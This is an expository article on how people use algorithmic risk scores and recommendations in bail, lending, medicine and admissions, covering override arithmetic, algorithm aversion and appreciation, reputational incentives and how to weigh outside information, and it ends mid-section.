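# Human decisions aided by algorithmic predictions: distrust of model advice, personal prejudice and the design of oversight

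## How a prediction becomes a human decision

In algorithm-aided decision making, a person sees a statistical estimate about a case and then makes the decision. Judges work this way when they set bail, and so do many loan officers, recruiters, doctors and child welfare caseworkers. The estimate, called a *prediction* or risk score, is a model's measure of how likely an outcome is, such as a borrower defaulting or a defendant missing a court date. Many systems also propose an action, called a *recommendation*, usually by comparing the prediction with a cut-off. A human decision that departs from the recommendation is an *override*.

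Overrides make it hard to evaluate decisions aided by a model. How much good or harm the model does depends on its accuracy and on whether people follow it when it is right and catch its mistakes.

### One bail case

Soon after an arrest in the United States, a judge sets the terms on which the person can go free before trial. In Dane County, Wisconsin, the main choice is between a signature bond, which requires no deposit, and cash bail, which the defendant must pay to the court before release. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses a randomised trial in the county that tested the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a points-based tool that uses nine facts about a person's age, current charge and criminal record, but not their race or gender.

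Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research (APPR), an initiative that helps courts adopt the tool, published the point tables in *Public Safety Assessment* (2020), so anyone can score a case by hand. Suppose police arrest a 21-year-old man for shoplifting. He has another charge pending, one earlier misdemeanour conviction, and one missed court date in the past two years.

| Recorded fact | Points: missing court | Points: new arrest | Points: new violent arrest |
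|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 or younger | not used | 2 | not used |
| Charge already pending | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Earlier misdemeanour conviction | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One recent missed court date | 2 | 1 | not used |
| Total | 4 | 7 | 2 |
| Result | 4 on a scale of 1 to 6 | 5 on a scale of 1 to 6 | no violence flag |

At 23, with the same record, he would have scored 4 for a new arrest instead of 5.

A further step turns the scores into a proposal. In Dane County, a fixed formula combines them with factors such as the county's resources and its tolerance for misbehaviour on release, and returns either "signature bond" or "cash bail". Other places build their own grid. APPR's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* calls the entries in that grid "presumptive" conditions, a starting point for the judge, and APPR avoids the word "recommendation". The label makes little difference here because the judge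 has a default to accept or depart from in both cases.

Where to set the cut-off is a question of values. A low cut-off imposes bail on more people who would have behaved well, and a high one lets through more people who will not. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) therefore treats the choice as normative, not empirical. In lending, the cut-off depends on what the bank stands to gain and lose. Suppose a bank loses the full $100 it lends whenever a borrower defaults. If the loan earns $10 in interest, lending is profitable only when the chance of default is below about 9% (10 divided by 110). If it earns $25, the limit rises to 20% (25 divided by 125). With the same prediction, a 15% chance of default, an applicant is refused in the first case and gets the loan in the second. For this reason, *On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers* (Scantamburlo, Baumann and Heitz, 2023)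 argues that fairness is a property of the whole decision system and that a prediction alone is neither fair nor unfair.

Suppose the formula returns cash bail for the shoplifting case. The defence lawyer then tells the judge two things that are not among the nine facts. The man was in hospital on the day of the hearing he missed, and he has just started a job. The judge also notices that he slouches, and it is late in a long session. The judge overrides the formula by ordering a signature bond.

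APPR expects judges to weigh outside information, including the severity of the charge, what lawyers and victims report, and the person's work and housing. The scores alone may not reflect how serious a charge is. Under the point tables, a 30-year-old with no record who faces a first-degree violent charge scores 1 on both six-point scales and gets no violence flag. APPR suggests that courts write extra guidance for such charges but keep exceptions few, since too many could undermine the rule.

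In practice, decision-makers often depart from the recommendation. In the Dane County trial, the judge saw the recommendation in 948 cases and overrode it in 232 (24%), being more lenient than the formula in 162 of those. In another 943 cases, the judge decided without seeing the recommendation, and the decision still matched it 70% of the time. Most of the agreement in the first group would therefore probably have happened anyway, so the 76% agreement rate does not measure how far the judge relied on the tool.

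### Notation and three questions

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe this process in notation. Y is the outcome, such as a new arrest, and X is the recorded information. The model's prediction is f(X), where f is the rule that turns the record into a score. The human prediction is g(X, U, noise), where U is information outside the record that bears on the outcome, and noise covers factors that carry little or no information about it, such as fatigue or a defendant's bearing. D is the decision.

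A judge in a courtroom cannot see whether a cue belongs to U or is noise. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi place expressions of remorse under U, but remorse belongs there only if people who express it behave differently after release. The judge's decision, D, also depends on more than the prediction, g. A judge may think a defendant unlikely to reoffend and still impose a harsh sentence for deterrence or retribution, so a researcher cannot simply infer the judge's prediction from the decision.

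The notation separates three questions that people often run together.

- **Does the model predict well?** This compares f(X) with Y.
- **Does the model beat the person?** This compares f(X) with g(X, U, noise).
- **Does the person with the model do better than either alone?** This compares D made with the model's advice against D made without it, and against the model's own recommendation.

A good answer to one of these questions does not guarantee a good answer to the next. For the first, researchers often report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen person who fails has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who does not. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A systematic review that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite found AUCs between 0.64 and 0.73 for six pretrial tools, including the PSA. Plain accuracy can mislead because, if only 5%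 of people reoffend, a model that never predicts reoffending is right 95% of the time.

The PSA has some predictive power, but in Dane County its recommendations alone misclassified more cases than the judge did, both for missed court dates and for new violent crime. The errors tended to be recommendations of cash bail for people who would have caused no trouble without it. Showing the judge the recommendation did not change the judge's error rate. Ben-Michael and colleagues could make these comparisons because the judge saw the recommendation in a randomly chosen set of cases. Ordinary court records would not have been enough, since nobody observes how a person given cash bail would have behaved without it (the problem of selective labels).

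Experiments suggest the same gap between a model's quality and its usefulness. In *Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen (2020) asked online participants to predict how defendants and loan applicants would behave, with or without a model's risk score. Participants were more accurate with the score in almost every condition, but they could not reliably judge the quality of the model's predictions or their own. Green and Chen conclude that evaluators should look first at the human's decisions rather than the model's output. That seems right, although paid online participants are a poor substitute for judges.

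### Formula against expert since 1928

By far the oldest of these questions is whether a formula can predict better than an expert. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess published a study of parole in Illinois. He took 21 facts about each prisoner, such as age, offence and work history, and counted how many were favourable. Recht (2025) reports the results in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*. One of the 68 men with at least 16 favourable factors offended again, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five. Predictions that a man would succeed were right 85% and 80% of the time for two prison psychiatrists, and 86% of the time for the count. Predictions of a violation were right 30% and 51% of the time for the psychiatrists, and 51% of the time for the count. The psychiatrists also left many cases undecided, while the count produced a prediction for every man.

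The psychologist Paul Meehl gathered about 20 such comparisons in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) describes a typical one. In 1943 Theodore Sarbin compared college counsellors' predictions of students' grades with those of an equation that used only an aptitude score and a high school record. The counsellors had this information too, along with personality and interest tests, an eight-page form and an interview. They predicted women's grades about as well as the equation did, and men's grades less well.

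By 1996 the tally had reached 136 studies. In 64 the formula was clearly better, in 64 the two were about equal, and in 8 the expert was clearly better. "Clearly" meant a gap about as large as 50% versus 60% correct. In most of the studies the experts had more information than the formula. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, the full account of that analysis by Grove, Zald and colleagues, reports that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average.

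Recht's reason is close to arithmetic. Once everyone agrees to judge forecasters by their average scores on the same data, the group's past rate is very hard to beat. Suppose 30% of people with the same recorded information X miss court, and each forecast's score is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for missing court, 0 for appearing), so that lower is better. The forecast with the best average score is 30% for everyone, which scores 0.21. An expert who says 10% for half of them and 50% for the other half, without being able to tell who is more likely to miss court, scores 0.25.

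That argument holds only if the outcomes are few and clear, the data are machine-readable, and the future resembles the past. Recht notes that some medical risk scores stay unchanged for decades although they lose their value within years. The argument also assumes that the expert and the formula use the same data, so it leaves open whether an expert with extra information can do better. The 136 studies suggest that extra information alone is seldom enough.

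### Why a person keeps the last word

Few courts let the formula decide, despite that record. According to APPR's *How the PSA Works*, the tool does not replace judicial discretion, and state and federal law, not a score, determine whether a court may detain someone.

Accuracy is only one reason to involve a human in a decision. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists nine roles that lawmakers may have in mind. The person may correct errors, act as a backstop in an emergency, give reasons, protect the dignity of those affected, or carry the blame. They may also stand in for human values, slow the process down, keep a job that would otherwise disappear, or connect the system to its users. A regulator who cares mainly about dignity might accept some loss of accuracy to protect it. Crootof and colleagues complain that lawmakers rarely specify which role they want, so nobody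 can tell whether the human is fulfilling it. Recht adds that averages matter most to those who run a system, while the people subject to its decisions care about their own cases.

### The arithmetic of overrides

Overriding a model's yes-or-no answers raises accuracy only if the model was wrong in more than half of the overridden cases. Suppose a model answers 1,000 cases and gets 800 right. A person overrides 200 of the answers, picked without skill, so the model's error rate among them is the same 20% as in the rest. The overrides correct 40 wrong answers and spoil 160 right ones. That leaves 800 + 40 − 160 = 680 correct answers, so accuracy falls from 80% to 68%.

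More generally, let k be the share of cases that the person overrides, and m the share of those in which the model was wrong. Every corrected error adds one right answer and every spoiled answer removes one, so

new accuracy = old accuracy + k × m − k × (1 − m) = old accuracy + k × (2m − 1).

The last term is positive only when m is greater than one half. Overrides therefore raise accuracy only if more than half of the overridden cases are model errors (the break-even rule).

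This threshold is harder to meet than it sounds. In the example, only 20% of all cases are errors, so the person must choose cases in which errors are more than two and a half times as common as usual. With a model that is right 90% of the time, they must be more than five times as common. Selective overriding can still help: 20 overrides, of which 15 hit real errors, would raise accuracy from 80% to 81%. Never overriding is not safe either, because it means following the model even when the person could have known it was wrong, which is over-reliance.

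Grove and Meehl applied the same logic to the old studies. Where expert and formula agree, they are right or wrong together, so any difference in their accuracy comes from cases where they disagree. Since experts did not do better overall, their departures from the formula cannot, on the whole, have been right more often than wrong. They allowed for clear exceptions. A formula may put the chance that a professor goes to the cinema on Friday at 84%, but anyone who learns that he is in a hip cast should ignore the formula. Grove and Meehl suspected that a few good departures of this kind were outnumbered by those that came from weighing ordinary facts inconsistently, and they advised experts to override the formula rarely and only on strong grounds.

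The one-half threshold assumes that both kinds of mistake are equally bad. If a court considers needless bail twice as harmful as a failure on release, overrides that replace cash bail with a signature bond reduce harm overall when more than a third of them correct the model. The threshold rises to two thirds if the court considers a failure twice as harmful as needless bail.

How often overrides clear the bar depends on why people make them, and there are four main causes.

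- **Distrust:** the judge gives the score little weight because a formula produced it, which is algorithm aversion if the score's accuracy does not justify the discount.
- **Outside information:** the judge knows something relevant that the model does not take as input, such as the hospital stay behind the missed hearing.
- **Other aims:** the judge accepts the prediction but also wants the decision to serve some other purpose, such as deterrence or keeping a defendant in work.
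- **Prejudice:** the judge holds a false belief about the defendant's group, or dislikes it, and treats the defendant differently as a result.

Of the four causes of an override, outside information gives the most direct reason to expect that the overridden cases are the model's mistakes. A judge who overrides the model to pursue another aim may lower predictive accuracy and still achieve that aim. When a judge orders a signature bond against a recommendation of cash bail, the court file looks the same whatever the cause.

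## Why people discount a model's advice

Researchers study why people depart from a model's score by running experiments in which they control what people see and pay them for accuracy. Psychologists have used such experiments mostly to study distrust. They find that many people readily use a model's advice until they see the model fail or the advice competes with their own judgement. These results do not support the view that people simply dislike advice from machines. Economists have also shown that people can discount good advice without disliking machines.

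### Losing faith after an error

The term *algorithm aversion* comes from Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015). Their participants played business school admissions officers. For each of a series of real past students, they saw eight facts, such as test scores, interview quality and work experience. They then predicted the student's percentile rank in the class on a measure that combined grades, classmates' respect, the prestige of the first employer, and later promotions and raises. A statistical model made its own prediction from the same facts.

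The first study had 361 participants and two stages. In the first stage, three groups reviewed 15 students and learned each student's true percentile. One group made forecasts, another saw the model's forecasts, and a third did both. A fourth group skipped this stage. In the second stage, everyone was given ten new students, with a $1 bonus for each forecast within 5 percentiles of the truth. Before starting, they had to choose whether all ten bonuses would depend on their own forecasts or on the model's.

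The model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.53 with the true results, against 0.16 for the participants' forecasts, and choosing the model would have earned participants $1.78 on average instead of $1.38. Yet people who had watched the model forecast were much less likely to choose it than people who had not. Seeing their own errors did not put people off their own forecasts in the same way. Across all five studies, people who saw both sets of forecasts were among the least likely to choose the model, even though 83% of them saw it do better.

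Two further studies used a task in which the model outperformed people by a much wider margin. Participants ranked US states by their number of departing airline passengers, and their error was almost twice the model's. Watching the model perform still made them less likely to choose it. The same happened in another study, where participants chose between the model's forecasts and a stranger's, so pride in one's own judgement cannot be the whole explanation. Pride may still contribute, since people were more willing to choose the model over a stranger than over themselves.

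Confidence ratings suggest that people judge a model more harshly than themselves. In the first study, people who had not seen the model perform rated their confidence in it at 3.0 to 3.2 out of 5, while those who had seen it perform rated it at 2.5 to 2.6. Participants' confidence in their own forecasts was between 2.5 and 2.7 in every group. Unrealistic expectations of the model probably contributed to the drop. In the larger airline study, participants with no experience of the task expected the model to place 30 of the 50 states exactly right and themselves to place 17, but the actual figures were about 6 and 2.

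This reaction is partly sensible, because anyone who expects 30 exactly correct predictions and sees far fewer should lower their opinion of the model. But switching to a worse forecaster is a mistake, and many participants made it even though they could tell which was better. In the larger airline study, among participants who thought the model was more likely than they were to be exactly right, 63% of those who had not seen it perform chose it, compared with 55% of those who had.

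That gap of 8 percentage points is modest, and the size of the effect varied with the task. Dietvorst and colleagues ran the larger airline study, with 1,036 people, because some similar earlier studies had given weaker results. People's confidence in their own forecasts also affected whether they chose the model. When the researchers paid for any forecast within 20 percentiles of the truth instead of 5, fewer people chose the model. Participants trusted the model as much as before, but the easier target had made them more confident in their own forecasts.

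Participants also had to use the model's forecasts unchanged or not at all. Later work found that people are more willing to use a forecast they can adjust. A judge or doctor, by contrast, can usually move part of the way towards the advice.

### Measuring how far advice moves people

Researchers measure partial use of advice by asking for an estimate, showing the advice and then asking for a final estimate. The *weight of advice* is the share of the distance to the advice that the person moves:

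weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a judge first estimates a 30% chance that a defendant will miss court, sees the model's prediction of 50%, and settles on 38%. The judge has moved 8 of the 20 points toward the model's prediction, so the weight of advice is 8/20 = 0.4. The weight is 0 if the judge ignores the advice and 1 if the judge adopts it. It is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, because the difference between them is zero.

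A low weight is not proof of algorithm aversion, because the best weight depends on how accurate each side is. Suppose that the errors of the person and the model each average out to zero and are unrelated to each other. Let H be the person's average squared error and M the model's. The weight that makes the final estimate most accurate is then

best weight = H / (H + M).

If H is 4 and M is 1, the best weight for the model is 0.8, so a judge who uses 0.4 gives it too little. If H is 1 and M is 4, the best weight is 0.2, so the same judge gives it too much.

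When the person and the model work from the same recorded information, their errors are usually related. With H at 4, M at 1 and a correlation of 0.5 between the errors, the best weight on the model's estimate rises from 0.8 to 1, which means the person's own estimate adds nothing. A person therefore needs either greater skill or some independent information to justify giving the model less than full weight.

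Outside the laboratory, researchers seldom know how much weight people should give to advice. Experimenters often avoid this problem by presenting the same advice under two labels, "algorithm" and "person". Any difference in the weight people give it must then come from the label, though experimenters still cannot tell whether either weight was right.

### Choosing an adviser and using advice

In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) compared labels in this way and found the opposite of aversion. Lay people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm, whether they were estimating a quantity from a picture, forecasting how popular songs would be, or predicting romantic attraction. The researchers call this effect *algorithm appreciation*.

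The findings on algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation conflict less than they appear to. Most participants in the aversion studies chose between the model's judgment and their own, while those in the appreciation studies mostly used advice from an outside source. When Logg and colleagues made people choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own, appreciation weakened. People may trust a model's judgment more than a stranger's but less than their own.

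The studies also differed in what participants had seen of the model. Dietvorst and colleagues found aversion after people had watched the model make mistakes, while participants who had not seen it perform were more confident in the model than in themselves. This fits with people appreciating an algorithm whose errors they have not seen. But seeing errors does not always destroy trust. Logg and colleagues cite older experiments in which people agreed more with an argument about a logic problem when it came from an "expert system" than when it came from a person, and continued to do so after seeing the system err.

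Professionals who make forecasts for a living gave algorithmic advice less weight than lay people did, which made their forecasts less accurate. This is worrying for courts and hospitals, where the people receiving the advice are experts.

The kind of task probably matters too. In a study by Dietvorst and colleagues, participants thought a human forecaster was better than the model at spotting exceptions and treating each case individually when the forecasts were about business school students, but not when they were about airline passenger numbers. People may therefore resist a formula more when the decision is about a person, as almost all decisions in bail, lending and hiring are.

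Later work on advice-taking has mostly supported algorithm appreciation over aversion. The conference paper *Does algorithm aversion occur in advice taking?* notes that evidence of aversion is scarce in experiments where people revise an estimate after seeing advice. In *Algorithm Appreciation Rather than Aversion in Judge-Advisor-Systems*, Darrah, Cheung and colleagues tested both algorithmic advice and advice that combined human and algorithmic input, and again found appreciation.

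Recent experiments at City St George's, University of London, measured both whose advice people preferred and how much the advice influenced them. More than 1,250 participants said whether they would rather have advice from a human or an AI system. They made an investment with real money at stake, received advice from one or the other at random, and could then revise the investment. Most preferred a human adviser, but both kinds of advice influenced them equally. The researchers compare the result to learning styles, since a person may prefer videos and still learn more from a text. The study appeared in *Personality and Social Psychology Bulletin*, according to *Неприязнь до штучного інтелекту не зменшує його впливу на людей*, a report by the Ukrainian outlet Ракурс.

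An earlier poster from the same university, Musso and Kappes (2023), *AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making*, describes two experiments of this design in more detail, with 138 and 578 people. In the first, participants marked their preference on a scale from 0 (strongly for AI) to 100 (strongly for a human). The average was 57, a mild lean towards humans. The average weight of advice was 0.43, with no difference between the two kinds of adviser, but people with a strong preference gave more weight to the adviser they preferred. Dislike of AI therefore had some effect, but probably too few people felt it strongly enough to shift the average.

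The City St George's researchers warn that people who dislike AI can still be swayed by its bad advice, and a newer experiment supports this. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026), people chose between two virtual index funds, one of which was better in every respect. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of correct choices by over 20 percentage points. When it promoted the worse fund, that share fell by almost 30 points. Human advisers with a financial incentive to persuade had a smaller effect. The chatbot's influence did not shrink when the researchers presented it as a bank's tool and disclosed the bank's interest. The danger in this experiment was over-reliance, although a chatbot that gives arguments is a different kind of adviser from a bare risk score.

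Other financial studies still find that people want a human involved. The University of Auckland's *Do investors trust AI for stock market predictions?* (2024) describes Gertjan Verdickt and Francesco Stradi's study of 3,600 Americans, who favoured human analysts' stock market forecasts over AI's. Women, Democrats and people who knew more about AI responded more to the AI forecasts. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025), a field experiment at a large European savings bank, customers were more likely to follow investment advice when a banker had the final say over the AI's proposal. The banker's involvement did not make the advice worse.

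Given these studies, a general dislike of algorithms is a weak explanation for why people override models. Aversion seems most likely when experts have seen the model fail and can rely on their own judgement instead. Judges, doctors and loan officers are often in that position, but they also have reasons other than distrust to discount a model's advice.

### Learning from only some of the cases

A doctor who wants to know whether a diagnostic model is better than they are needs to see how its advice turns out, but often cannot. Francis de Véricourt and Huseyin Gurkan of ESMT Berlin, a business school, built a mathematical model of this problem. Neuroscience News describes their work in *Learning Bias, Not Distrust*. In their example, a machine advises a doctor on whether to perform a biopsy, and the doctor decides. Only a biopsy reveals whether the machine was right.

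| Machine's advice | Doctor's decision | What the doctor learns about the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Biopsy | Biopsy | Whether it was right |
| Biopsy | No biopsy | Nothing |
| No biopsy | Biopsy | Whether it was right |
| No biopsy | No biopsy | Nothing |

The second row causes the most trouble because only disagreements can show whether the doctor or the machine is better, and here the doctor doesn't see the outcomes of one of the two kinds of disagreement. Suppose the machine advises a biopsy for 100 patients whom the doctor would have sent home, and 60 of them are ill. A doctor who starts out slightly doubtful sends all 100 home, gets no evidence, and stays just as doubtful. A doctor who starts out slightly more trusting does the biopsies, finds the 60 illnesses, and learns to follow the machine. A small difference in starting beliefs becomes permanent, even though the two doctors have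 the same skill and use the same machine.

In practice, some missed illnesses would come to light later, so the doctor would get more feedback than in this example. De Véricourt and Gurkan find several ways in which learning can still fail. The doctor may never settle on how far to trust the machine, and keep overruling it regularly without ignoring it entirely. The doctor may also wrongly conclude that the machine is better. Both failures can occur even when the doctor updates their beliefs correctly from everything they see.

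Judges see how defendants behave on bail only for those they release, just as doctors see biopsy results only for the patients they biopsy. Selective labels therefore mislead judges as well as researchers.

The learning trap cannot explain the results of Dietvorst and colleagues, whose participants learned the true answer in every practice case. The remedy depends on the cause, because more feedback would help a doctor who has never seen the model be right, but could increase distrust in someone who loses faith at the first mistake.

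Full feedback can also mislead people. *Learning to choose between advisors, algorithmic and human, over repeated interactions* reports five experiments with 1,351 people. In the first, experienced participants tended to recommend the option that was better most of the time, even when it was worse on average. For example, a model might be slightly further from the truth than a human adviser in nine cases out of ten and far closer in the tenth. The model may have the smaller average error, but someone who judges advisers by how often each is closer will prefer the human.

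### Overriding to look skilled

A worker may also override a model they know is better. *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (Weitzner, 2024) shows how this can happen when a manager uses the worker's forecasts to judge the worker's ability.

In Weitzner's model, a worker predicts which of two equally likely outcomes will occur. The worker has a private signal, and both worker and manager can see the algorithm's prediction. Workers are equally likely to be high-skill, with a signal more accurate than the algorithm, or low-skill, with a less accurate one. Only the worker knows which type they are. The manager sees the worker's forecast and later the outcome, then updates their belief about the worker's skill. The worker wants that belief to be as favourable as possible.

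Without the algorithm, the manager can judge the worker only by whether the forecast was right, so both types of worker do best by reporting their own signal honestly.

Ideally, high-skill workers would report their own signal and low-skill workers would copy the algorithm, but this arrangement is unstable. If only high-skill workers overrode the algorithm, an override would prove skill even when it was wrong, so every low-skill worker would want to override too. In any equilibrium, where nobody gains by changing their behaviour, low-skill workers must therefore override the algorithm at least some of the time.

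To see how large the loss can be, suppose the low-skill worker is right 60% of the time, the algorithm 70% and the high-skill worker 80%. Under the ideal arrangement, average accuracy would be 75%, halfway between the algorithm's and the high-skill worker's. In the equilibrium of Weitzner's model with these figures, low-skill workers override the algorithm in about 89% of the cases where they disagree with it. The manager's belief that the worker is highly skilled then depends on what happened, as follows.

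| Worker's choice | If the forecast is right | If the forecast is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides the algorithm | 60% | 36% |
| Agrees with the algorithm | 55% | 30% |

An override earns more credit than agreement in both columns. When a low-skill worker disagrees with the algorithm, the worker's own signal is right only 39% of the time. The extra credit for overriding exactly offsets the greater risk of being wrong, so either choice leads to an expected belief of about 45%. Low-skill workers are right about 61% of the time, but would be right 70% of the time if they copied the algorithm. Average accuracy across both types is about 71%, so the firm gains almost nothing by adding workers to the algorithm.

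Weitzner also finds that a less accurate algorithm leads to more of this behaviour, for two reasons. Overriding a weaker algorithm reduces accuracy by less. High-skill workers also disagree with it more often, so an override looks more like a sign of skill.

The model rests on the strong assumptions that workers know how good they are, care only about their reputation, and have a manager who eventually sees every outcome. A bail judge's superiors do not see every outcome, and many decision-makers also care about the people they decide on. Still, there is some direct evidence for the central idea. Weitzner cites an experiment in which patients rated doctors lower if they used computerised recommendations. Where clients or managers think that way, following an algorithm's advice hurts a professional's reputation even when the advice is right.

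### Unequal blame for errors

Reputation can also depend on which kind of mistake a person makes. If a judge releases a defendant who then commits a violent crime, the newspapers may report it, but nobody finds out if a judge detains someone who would have behaved well. A judge who worries about blame will therefore treat the two errors differently, whatever they think of the model.

The judge's cut-off then depends on the cost of each error, as a bank's does in lending, except that here the costs are personal. Let F be the cost to the judge of a release that goes wrong, and N the cost of a needless detention. If the model's prediction of failure on release is p, and the judge accepts it, detention is the better choice for the judge when

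p > N / (N + F).

A judge who considers a failed release and a needless detention equally bad will detain anyone with a risk above 50%. If the judge considers a failed release three times as bad, the threshold falls to 25%.

Elections offer a way to test this, because they make a public mistake more damaging to a judge for a few months. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) studied bail judges who faced competitive partisan elections. They used a difference-in-differences design (described in the online appendix) to compare changes in these judges' decisions in the quarters around an election with changes in a comparison group. Just before an election, judges were much more likely to follow the algorithm's recommendation to detain high-risk defendants. Soon afterwards, their release decisions returned to normal.

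A change in the consequences of error explains this pattern better than distrust does. An election does not change an algorithm's accuracy, and judges are unlikely to have gained and then lost faith in it within a few months.

The judges may simply have become harsher before elections, which would make them agree more often with recommendations to detain even if they paid no more attention to the algorithm. Rates of pretrial misconduct hardly changed, so there is no sign that the judges used the advice more skilfully. Angelova and colleagues conclude that this kind of public scrutiny does not make judges use predictions more effectively.

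A recommendation can also reduce the blame a judge faces if a release goes wrong, and this seems to have happened in Kentucky. The same judge might therefore follow lenient advice when it reduces the blame and ignore it when they would still be criticized for the decision.

### A score that barely moved admissions officers

Most of this evidence comes from laboratories, mathematical models or court records. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in the admissions office of a highly selective US university, with 19,545 applications from the 2022 admissions cycle. The trial shows how hard it is to tell, in practice, why people discount a model's advice.

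The university had stopped requiring standardised test scores, and applications had risen. To help officers decide where to spend their time, it gave them a score from 1 to 10 for each applicant, based on a model's estimate of the applicant's chance of admission. Whatever the score, officers read the whole file and made the decision.

Lee and colleagues trained two models that were about equally accurate, one on a single year of past applications and the other on two years, because it would have been unethical to give some applicants a deliberately worse score. The models gave different scores to 73% of applicants, or 14,305 people, and the average gap across all applicants was about 1.5 points. For each application, the officer saw one of the two scores, chosen at random, so luck decided whether an applicant with different scores got the higher or the lower one.

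Which score officers happened to see made little difference to admissions. Among applicants whom the two models scored differently, about 4.0% were admitted when officers saw the lower score and 4.4% when they saw the higher one. The difference of 0.42 percentage points had a standard error of 0.33, so it could easily be due to chance. The effect did not consistently grow with the gap between the two scores. The result was much the same among applicants with a score of 9 or 10 from at least one model, who had the best chance of getting in.

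The trial rules out effects of more than about one percentage point. But so few applicants got in that one point would be a quarter of a typical applicant's chance, so there could still have been an effect that an applicant would care about.

Lee and colleagues say their design cannot settle whether the officers distrusted the score or used it sensibly. Officers may have given the score little weight, or they may have taken it seriously but treated small differences, such as a 6 instead of a 5, as unimportant. The first explanation looks more likely, because officers who took the score seriously should have reacted to gaps of four or five points. But few applicants had gaps that large, so the evidence on them is weak.

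Lee and colleagues also note that applicants with higher scores were more likely to be admitted, and they take this as a sign that the scores mattered. This is weak evidence because they had trained the models to predict the university's past decisions, so high scorers would have been more likely to get in even if no officer had looked at the scores.

Giving the model's advice little weight could still have been good judgement. The model condensed information that was already in the file, and it lacked the recommendation letters and school counsellors' reports that officers could read. It also predicted what officers had decided in the past, not how well a student would do. An officer who had read the whole file had little to learn from a forecast of their own office's decision, so the best weight may have been close to zero.

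The officers' response is therefore not evidence of algorithm aversion. To test for that, researchers would need a measure of which decisions were right. University grades might be a partial measure, but the university would have them only for applicants who were admitted and enrolled.

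## Information the model does not have

The admissions officers could read recommendation letters that their model could not. Such outside information justifies an override only if it changes a person's chance of the outcome, given the recorded information the model has already used.

### The broken leg

A formula would wrongly predict the Friday night plans of the professor in the hip cast. This example comes from an older one by Meehl, in which the injury was a broken leg. Psychologists now use the term "broken-leg" cue for a fact outside the formula that plainly overturns its prediction.

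The broken-leg example is persuasive because it is extreme. Anyone can verify a plaster cast, people wearing one hardly ever go to the cinema, and broken legs are so rare that nobody would think to include them in a formula for predicting cinema visits. Most of what a judge hears in court is weaker evidence. A new job may lower the chance that a defendant misses a hearing, but plenty of employed people miss hearings, and the defence lawyer has a reason to make the job sound secure.

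In the earlier notation, outside information U justifies a new prediction only if the probability of Y given both X and U differs from the probability of Y given X alone. It justifies an override only if the new probability also falls on the other side of the cut-off.

### How far a cue should move a prediction

Suppose the model estimates a 20% chance that a defendant will miss court. The judge then learns that the defendant has no fixed address, which the model does not take as input. To work out the new probability, the judge needs the *likelihood ratio*, which is the share of people who miss court that have no fixed address divided by the same share among people who appear.

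In a hypothetical group of 1,000 defendants with the same recorded information as this one, the cue applies to 40% of those who will miss court and 10% of those who will appear, so its likelihood ratio is 4.

| | Miss court | Appear | Chance of missing court |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fixed address | 80 | 80 | 50% |
| Fixed address | 120 | 720 | 14% |
| All | 200 | 800 | 20% |

The same answer comes from a short calculation with odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. A probability of 20% means odds of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. Then

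new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio = 0.25 × 4 = 1,

and odds of 1 mean a probability of 50%. The last column of the table also contains a less obvious point: a judge who checks and finds that the defendant does have an address should lower the estimate a little, from 20% to 14%.

Whether the cue justifies an override depends on the predicted risk before the judge considers the cue. If the court's cut-off is 40%, a cue that raises the risk from 20% to 50% justifies one. The same cue would raise a predicted risk of 5% only to 17%, so the judge should still follow the recommendation. To justify an override for that defendant, a cue would need a likelihood ratio of nearly 13.

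Judges rarely know these ratios. They have to guess them from experience, which selective labels distort.

### Counting the same fact twice

The likelihood ratio must come from people with the same recorded information as the defendant. If judges take it from defendants in general, they may count again something that the model has already counted.

Suppose 11% of all defendants miss court (odds of 0.125), and unemployment doubles the odds. A model that uses employment status will give an otherwise typical unemployed defendant odds of 0.25, or 20%. A judge who sees the 20%, notices that the defendant has no job and doubles the odds again will arrive at 33%, because the judge has counted the same information twice.

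Partial overlap with the model's inputs is harder to notice. Homelessness may have a likelihood ratio of 4 among defendants in general but only 1.5 among unemployed ones, since many people without a home also lack a job. If the model already uses employment and estimates 20% for an unemployed defendant, learning that the defendant is homeless should raise the estimate to 27%, not 50%.

For *Overriding (In)justice*, Riley (2024) interviewed pretrial officers, who calculate risk scores and write reports for the court. One officer in Virginia, explaining why she sometimes overrides a recommendation to release, described a daily heroin user with no home, job, friends or family who she thought would end up "right back here or dead". Virginia's score already includes employment and a history of drug abuse, so part of her reasoning counts those facts twice. The defendant's homelessness and isolation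 may be new information. She was also worried that the defendant would come to harm, whereas the score concerns missed hearings and new arrests.

A model also adds less to a person's judgement when both rely on the same information. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), by Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, presents a mathematical model of advice in which the benefit of AI assistance depends partly on how much the AI's information adds to what the person already knows. A person who treats shared evidence as independent will overestimate how much the AI's information adds.

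### The same weight in every case

Another mistake is to always average one's own estimate with the model's prediction. Someone who does this has a weight of advice of 0.5 whether or not they have information about the case that the model lacks.

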